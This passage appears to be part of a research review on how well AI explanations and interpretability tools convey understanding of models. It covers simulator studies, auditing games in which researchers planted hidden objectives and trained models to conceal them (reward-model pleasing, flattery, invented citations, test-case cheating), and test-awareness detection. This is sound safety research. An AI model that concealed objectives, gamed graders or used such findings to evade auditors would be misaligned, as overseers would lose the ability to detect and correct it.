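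The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave only "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Simulators averaged 0.712 with either. Explicitly telling them to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when they disagreed, generally lowered their scores.

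Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task. They do not claim to have proved that simulators ignore explanations, since the explanations may have contained little that was useful. A simulator's total score is weak evidence about an explanation unless researchers subtract the score it gets without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did. Subtraction removes the credit for solving the task directly, but a small gain could still mean either that the explanation was poor or that the simulator made little use of it.

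### Hidden class names and leaked answers

A second version of ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" to keep simulators from solving the task directly. A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label the classifier would use, and only the examples and explanations can help it do so.

An explanation can reveal what the labels mean. If it associates Class_0 with "D.D.S." and "teeth", the simulator can infer that Class_0 means dentist and sort the new biographies using its own knowledge, without learning anything about how this classifier differs from any other.

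Poché and colleagues exposed the problem by testing a deliberately empty explanation that uses the class names themselves as concepts. For example, it gives the concept "surgeon" as the reason the classifier chooses Class_0. When the class names were visible, this explanation raised the score by only 0.002 over no explanation. When the names were hidden, it raised the score by 0.138, which was 0.022 more than the best real method.

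When a real method beats no explanation in this version, it may therefore do so partly by revealing the labels. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because synonyms and typical words reveal them too. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation as a baseline whenever class names are hidden. A method that does not beat this baseline has not been shown to convey more than the labels.

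They also recommend testing simulators on more of the classifier's mistakes. When the classifier is right, a simulator that solves the task correctly also predicts the classifier's answer, whereas the mistakes show what is peculiar to the classifier. For the same reason, they favour new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. They want researchers to use several simulators and report each one's results separately, since an average would have hidden the reversal with Llama. They ask for enough repetitions to give stable estimates, and for effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

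Their advice to prefer better language models may conflict with their other advice. A more capable simulator follows explanations better, but it also solves more tasks without them. Poché and colleagues tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and without extended reasoning, so it is unclear which effect would be larger in the strongest current models. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the stronger simulators were more accurate but gained less from explanations.

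### How often simulators and people agree

A simulator with all these faults could still be a good substitute for people if people had the same faults to the same degree. Hong and Roth could check this because they asked language models the same questions as their volunteers. The model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. Two people would not always agree either, but a coin toss would match people's answers half the time.

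People and a simulator will inevitably agree on some questions if both are often right. Suppose that people predict 63 per cent of GPT-4's answers correctly and a simulator predicts 80 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 50 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 7 per cent, so they would agree on about 58 per cent. The observed agreement may therefore reflect little more than how accurate each is.

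The simulators also gained far more from explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two simulators and 15 for the stronger, compared with 2 for the volunteers. But the simulators could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. Much of the simulators' gain came from declining less often.

In one set of results, much of the gain came from the simulator declining to predict less often. With follow-up questions written by GPT-4, the weaker simulator made a prediction on 57 per cent of items without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and on 91 per cent with them. Its overall accuracy, which counts declined items as wrong, rose from 48 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy on the items it did predict rose only from 84 to 88 per cent. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, its overall accuracy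 would have risen from about 69 to 85 per cent. That gain is half the published one, but still much larger than the one point people gained on questions of this kind.

Researchers still rank explanations by how much they help a simulator. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which appeared a few months after the experiment with volunteers, used GPT-5 mini as the simulator to compare explanations of how language models answer questions about a passage. Hong and Roth justify using a model by citing evidence that language models can approximate human judgements, and they present their results as guidance on which form of explanation to use. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how closely a simulator's gains match what people would understand.

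Step-by-step reasoning performed best in the comparison. With Llama 3 8B's reasoning, GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's exact answer 24.0 percentage points more often. But the same reasoning also improved its predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

One example suggests where the improvement came from. The question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. When shown the model's reasoning, which pointed out the mismatch, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The explanation helped GPT-5 mini read the passage more carefully, but a careful person might have noticed the mismatch without it.

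### Surrogate participants in five human studies

A simulator might identify which explanations help people most even if its individual answers differ from theirs. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) tested this by replacing the participants in adapted versions of five earlier studies with 14 models that handle text and images, then comparing how the models and the original participants ranked the types of explanation. The researchers compare the models to two thermometers that both read too high but can still show which of two rooms is warmer, as long as their errors are similar.

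The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means models and people produced the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

| Original study | What the score measured | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Willingness to see the film | 0.76 |
| Teaching a rule | Correct predictions on new cases | 0.71 |
| Estimating people's income | Correct answers with an AI's advice | 0.67 |
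| Improving a classifier | Accuracy after changing the training data | 0.57 |
| Rejected loan applications | Willingness to follow advice on getting a loan | 0.51 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The studies on teaching, income and improving a classifier each compared only three conditions, which can be ordered in six ways. Three of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would reach 0.5 half the time and a perfect correlation one time in six. The loan result measures whether models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes, not whether their ratings agreed with people's.

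The teaching study comes closest to forward simulation. The original participants learned about blood alcohol levels and then predicted the results for new cases. Those taught with counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have altered a result, scored 63.6 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for those taught with causal explanations and 59.0 per cent for those given no explanation. The models probably knew the formula for blood alcohol already, so Kenny and colleagues gave them an invented rule with unnamed features. For 13 of the 14 models, the ranking of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, and eight models matched it exactly. But the models were learning a different rule from the participants, and the human averages are close enough that another group of participants might have produced a different ranking. The published uncertainty intervals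 treat the human ranking as fixed, so they do not account for this possibility.

Improving a classifier resembles the repair experiments. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals did best when given information about both the data and the model. Twelve of the 14 surrogate models ranked the conditions in an order that correlated positively with the professionals' ranking. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, were among the newest and had correlations of −0.5, so a more recent model is not necessarily a better surrogate.

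Kenny and colleagues also ran a test on classifying biographies but left it out of their main results. The models did so well without explanations that adding them could improve their answers only slightly. Poché and colleagues had found a similar problem with tasks that simulators can solve directly.

Models reproduced the order of two conditions more often when the human study found a large difference between them (a correlation of 0.54 over 26 comparisons). Surrogates therefore seem most reliable for differences that even a small human study could detect, and least reliable for small differences, where saving money would justify replacing people. Kenny and colleagues recommend using surrogates to complement user studies, for example to choose which explanations to test on people. They also caution that similar results do not show that models and people reach conclusions in similar ways.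 We may therefore learn nothing about people's mental models from a surrogate that ranks explanations correctly.

### Correcting simulators with human data

Social scientists face the same question when they use language models in place of human survey respondents or experimental participants. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that a model's agreement with people in one experiment cannot rule out systematic errors in another. They cite a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. The models also produced statistically significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

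Such false positives would be especially damaging in research on explanations, where many studies of people find no clear benefit. For example, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer and confidence. A simulator that benefits from almost any explanation would have missed this.

Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploring ideas and improving study design. To draw conclusions about people, they recommend statistical calibration, which uses some human data to correct the simulated results. Suppose explanations raise a simulator's accuracy by 10 points on 7,000 questions. People also make predictions on a random sample of 300 of those questions, where they gain 3 points and the simulator gains 10. The simulator overestimated the benefit by 7 points on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 7,000 questions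 is 3 points.

Calibration removes the average error, but it saves money only if the simulator's answers track people's closely. Hong and Roth's agreement rate of about 60 per cent would correspond to a correlation of only 0.2 if people and the simulator each answered yes half the time. Even an ideal correction would then reduce the number of human answers needed by only about 4 per cent, for example from 100 to 96.

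## Interpretability tools judged by finding hidden behaviour and by predicting prompt edits

Language models that stand in for human predictors usually receive only text, such as a model's answer and its explanation of that answer. Researchers with access to the model being predicted can also examine the numbers it computes while answering, and they have built tools that translate these numbers into a readable form. Such tools have helped investigators find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model, but the same kinds of tool did not help predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

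### Three tools for reading activations

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to turn each activation into a code and then rebuild the activation from it. A penalty limits how much of the code the network can use at once, so it has to represent each activation as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, from a large stock.

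Nothing in this training makes the features meaningful to people. After training, a person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A label might be "criticism of governments", for example. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label may accurately predict when a feature is active but describe only something that tends to accompany what actually activates it.

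An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An investigator chooses a stretch of text, gives the oracle the other model's activations on that text and asks, for example, which word that model is keeping secret. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, so they rely on it to generalise to other questions.

Natural-language autoencoders do not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. The overall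 quality of the reconstructions is

1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. But the original description also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in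 Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Finding out whether the descriptions help anyone understand a model therefore requires a separate test.

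### Human teams look for a hidden objective

One such test is the auditing game. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave human teams a model whose hidden objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. They had also trained it to conceal this objective. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a later game with the same model, the objective led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Investigators had to find the single motive behind them.

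*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The techniques in the game included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no access to the model's internals. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

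The result was striking, but with only four teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. Anthropic also notes that the interpretability tools helped auditors win this game by letting them trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. In practice, the relevant data may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

Anthropic therefore repeated the game with AI agents that could not see the data behind the hidden objective. Agents with natural-language autoencoders found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for agents without them, even with other interpretability tools. The relative improvement is large, but agents with the autoencoders still failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

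### AI agents take the place of the teams

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because auditors are scarce and cannot play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, source and method.

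The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools used no information about the tested model's internals. With each, another language model wrote a large batch of varied prompts, and the agent received all the responses at once. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when the tested model continued raw text, 53.2 per cent when it wrote the user's messages and 51.6 per cent when the tool supplied the first words of its replies.

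The five tools that used internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Activation oracles were among the better tools, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The study did not include natural-language autoencoders.

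These averages include some clear successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. In the easiest version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about policy. However, the agent did slightly better with two of the batch-prompting tools, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs with each.

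In other cases, a tool provided relevant information that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed an active feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A poor score in an auditing game can therefore be due to a weak investigator as much as a weak tool.

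### What finding one fault shows

An investigator who finds the planted fault may understand little else about the model. Someone could discover that a model favours Russia in policy discussions but be unable to predict its medical advice, or even which policy questions bring out the bias. Allowing ten guesses makes success even weaker evidence of understanding, because an agent that lists ten suspicions without knowing which is right gets the same credit as one that is sure of its answer.

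The scoring can also miss real understanding. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent might correctly identify one of those and get no credit.

Researchers can test whether a tool helps predict a model's decisions, as well as whether it helps name a fault. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on three of the ten facts in its description. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and then had to predict the model's decisions on new cases.

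When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, agents predicted 75.0 per cent of decisions correctly without a tool and 74.9 per cent with a sparse autoencoder. So sparse autoencoders did not help with prediction, even though the behaviour had been planted. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders' output mostly reflected which facts the model had read, rather than which ones determined its decision. A different kind of tool, which measures how strongly each fact affects the decision, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. When researchers had trained the models to explain their rules truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any tool.

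### The same behaviour, trained in differently

How researchers train a behaviour into a model also affects how easily others can find it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours.

Szablewski and colleagues examined this more closely with models trained to state false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian food or mention submarines when discussing military matters. They used up to seven methods to train each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might be easier to find in one version only because that version showed it more often.

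The versions still differed widely in how easily interpretability tools revealed the quirk. No training method consistently produced the easiest models, but the most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training, often produced some of the hardest. The researchers also taught the quirks to fresh models by training them to imitate the original models' responses. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1 per cent of the time on the original models but only 16.3 per cent on the imitators. This may be because the original training texts were unnatural in style and left detectable traces in the original models that the imitators did not acquire.

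The tools also worked best when investigators could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. An auditor of a commercial model may not have such a version.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) traces some of the variation to accidental damage. Two of the cake models each showed their false beliefs 71 per cent of the time, but one repeated itself when answering ordinary questions. Across 19 of Szablewski's models, the quirk was easier to read from the activations of models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The activations were read with the logit lens, a simple tool that converts an activation into the words it most favours.

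The relation was sometimes reversed. Among the medical models that Wang and colleagues trained to be biased, those with a gender bias revealed less of it the better they had kept their ability to chat (a correlation of −0.40), while those with a racial bias revealed more of it the better they had kept their medical accuracy (0.49). These are only correlations, and there is no simple way to use them to correct an auditing score for damage to the model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models built in many different ways and not relying on the result from any single model.

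### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Another way to avoid these problems is to study behaviour that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated process that finds odd behaviour in ordinary models and tests what causes it. One example involves Gemma 3 27B and an animation script containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min".

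1. **Sample.** The process runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. One user had asked Gemma to explain the animation script.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of the function, for example by claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns numbers from 2 to 11.
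3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and collects new responses each time. When it renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it.
4. **Verify.** A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, in this case that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

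Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects of the edits as the answer key, rather than the explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims where the change fell in between. Renaming the inputs reduced the error from 87 to 3 per cent of responses, so the claim about that edit counted as true.

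The gap between the thresholds matters because the measurements are noisy. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt will differ by more than about 25 percentage points about 5% of the time. The false claims were also fairly hard to reject, since each described an edit that the investigating agent had thought worth trying.

An AI agent then read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true, which is a form of counterfactual simulation. In the baseline condition, which served as the control, it saw nothing else. In the other conditions, it could also consult one of the three tools up to five times.

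The scores below come from 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
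| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any agent's score, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues varied how many times the agents consulted the tools and how much output they saw, and had another AI system spend a night looking for better instructions and settings, but the tools still did not raise scores.

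### Why the tools did not help

The agent needed to know whether the feature of the prompt that the edit would change caused the behaviour. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both, but the agent could usually see both in the transcript. The causal link was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only three of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). Checking the descriptions of every token raised the figure to only 1.2 per cent, so the agent had not simply looked in the wrong places.

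Weaker hints were more common. Karvonen and colleagues found at least one description that supported the link for 47 per cent of true claims, but also for 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only predictions raised the score by 0.001, so a careful reader could already infer most of what they showed from the transcript.

The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on between a tenth and a sixth of the claims, usually to say that the edit would make no difference. This raised its accuracy on false claims from 74 to 81 per cent but lowered it on true claims from 73 to 63 per cent. Opus may have treated the absence of a causal link from the autoencoder's output as evidence that no link existed.

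The descriptions helped the agent in some cases but not in others. In one case, Gemma had explained a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising a program, when it was a by-product of software that reconstructs source code from finished programs. The agent at first predicted that Gemma would explain the code differently without its surroundings. But the descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation at every token, which suggested a memorised association, so the agent correctly changed its prediction.

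In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. The agent had leaned towards the right answer with only the transcript.

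### Why the two tasks disagree

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model has a secret word, investigators can check which concepts are active as it begins its reply and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misreads randomNum, the names "max" and "min" are already in the conversation. A tool that lists active concepts will find them, but also many others unrelated to the error.

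Finding a hidden behaviour also requires coming up with a good hypothesis, whereas in CHIVE the hypothesis is given and only has to be checked. Defenders of interpretability tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses. To test whether a tool was needed for this, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a model's behaviour, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. The cause was among the models' first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts in every case. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, and may have included the details most relevant to them.

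The activations themselves may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, raise this possibility after a related test. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they used an autoencoder's description to judge whether the mark had misled it. Several improvements to the autoencoder helped on most of their other tests but not on this one. The information may instead be present in the activations, but the training may not reward the autoencoder for reporting it. Karvonen and colleagues add that investigators may have to study the model's weights as well as its activations.

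### How far the null result reaches

Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools might work better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, because it might have a clearer internal representation. That is possible but untested, and the tools' failure on behaviours with simple causes gives little reason to expect them to succeed on complicated ones.

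The task also has no practical use in itself, since anyone who can run the model could make the edit and see what happens. Companies use the tools when no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. CHIVE is therefore another of the proxy tasks that interpretability researchers argue about, and its results may not carry over to these practical uses. But any test with an answer key will have this weakness, because there must be a way to get the answers without the tools.

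Companies also often want to know what a model believed, and CHIVE did not examine claims of that kind. In Anthropic's safety tests, natural-language autoencoders indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. Šekrst and Geld accept that the tool detects some difference between tests and real use, but argue that the activation might represent how artificial the prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested.

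Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about a model's beliefs often imply a prediction about its behaviour. If a tool indicates that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction without that belief. Their results cast doubt on such inferences, and they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as "suggestive evidence" until experiments confirm them. The advice seems right even if the tools turn out to work better on sophisticated behaviour, since nobody has shown that yet.

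The agents were also limited to reading activations, so the null result does not cover tools for intervening in a model. Changing activations, as in the experiment with the rabbit and the mouse, would have come close to running the edit and finding out the answer. It is also unclear how much the agents could have improved, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

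A high score would not have shown that a predictor understood the model's internals, either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behaviour, and it then predicted the effects of prompt edits about as well as Opus did from the transcript. A Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen did equally well. It had no access to Qwen's activations, so it must have learned from the pattern of past results.

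### From AI predictors to people

The predictors in CHIVE and the auditors in AuditBench were all AI agents, so these results are only indirect evidence about human understanding. Like the simulators that solved a classifier's task themselves, Opus may have scored well from the transcript because of what it already knew about code and language models, and someone who knows less about them could gain more from a tool.

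Bazzani and Mossing's results show how much the usefulness of an autoencoder's descriptions can depend on the reader. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a writer's age group or the period of a book. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the text. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions could add less.

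People might also do worse with the tools than without them, because they would have to work through pages of fluent descriptions, some of them false. Gemini did much worse when it tried. Researchers could test whether people do too by giving them the same claims about prompt edits, withholding the tool from a randomly chosen half, and asking everyone to explain their predictions. For randomNum, a participant who mentioned the names of the inputs would have understood the error, whereas one who predicted a change only because the edit touched the code would have been right for the wrong reason.

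## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

In the experiments described so far, people or AI agents had to predict, repair or diagnose a model. People may also want to use a model to learn something nobody knows yet, and their own improvement is then the proxy for their understanding. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, and taught them to the players through example positions. Kim and colleagues had this study in mind when they suggested a player's rating as a fallback measure, but Schut and colleagues measured how many puzzles the players solved, not their ratings.

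### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero then plays the first move of the sequence that looks best. Schut and colleagues assumed that such a sequence usually follows a plan, and that the plan depends on some concept, such as giving the pieces more room. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations.

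To find one, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line with a clearly worse line that the search had rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected lines, they looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The product v · z multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results, so it measures how strongly the concept is present. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.2, 0.9) in the chosen line and (0.8, 0.3) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1) gives 0.9 for the chosen line and 0.3 for the rejected one, so it meets the condition. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

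Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so many directions would separate the good lines from the rejected ones. Schut and colleagues preferred directions in which most entries are zero. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, because each extra comparison rules out more directions. Even so, a direction that separates the lines may not be what made AlphaZero prefer the good ones.

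### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many of these directions are not useful for teaching, because some apply only to a single position and others represent ideas that players already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that researchers can read many human chess concepts from the network. To find more advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

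They then tested whether another AI could learn each concept. They collected prototypes, positions where AlphaZero's chosen line shows more of the concept than a rejected line does, according to the inequality above. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the later version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. It trained on some of the prototypes and was tested on the rest. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

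A novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Schut and colleagues reconstructed each concept's vector v from a limited number of directions found in human games, then from the same number found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tested. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

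Grandmasters may already know a concept that passes the novelty test, which shows only that the concept is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human games. They may understand an idea that they rarely play, and Schut and colleagues accept that a novel concept can be a new combination of familiar ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence that strong chess programs represent the game in unfamiliar ways. In a different network that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but the deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent.

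### Three rounds with four grandmasters

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

1. **Solve.** The players looked for the best move in each position and described their thinking.
2. **Study.** They saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's best continuations, but no explanation in words.
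3. **Solve again.** They looked for the best move in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the two solving rounds. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, adds that the players worked at home and had two hours for each solving round and one hour for studying. An answer counted as wrong if the player chose AlphaZero's move for the wrong reasons.

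In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seems to waste time, but the pawn's advance leaves the black king exposed. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

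| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

All four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

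### Other explanations for the higher scores

The players solved 11 more puzzles after studying, an average of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, and the changes add up to 11, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but even with the smallest possible standard error, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept.

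The result also depends heavily on the first player, who contributed five of the 11 extra solutions. The other three together went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a difference that could plausibly be luck. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty between rounds. Random assignment meant that the final round was not systematically easier, but with only four puzzles per concept in each round, one set could easily have been easier than the other. Schut and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept.

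The study had no control group, so the players may have improved through practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top players, who routinely look for such moves. But in the first round, these players missed three-quarters of the solutions with their usual search. After seeing a dozen or more puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong, they could have become more suspicious of natural moves without learning any particular concept.

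Some of the AI students trained on random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had no equivalent. Students taught a single concept also got better at random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the grandmasters' improvement could have been general too. Even with only four grandmasters, the study could have checked for this by having each one also solve puzzles, before and after the lesson, on concepts that only another player had studied. If they had improved just as much on those puzzles, the particular concepts they studied could not explain the gain.

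The novelty filter makes it less likely that the lesson merely reminded players of standard themes. It does not rule out that they learned something general about AlphaZero's style, because that style is also rare in human games.

### What the players understood

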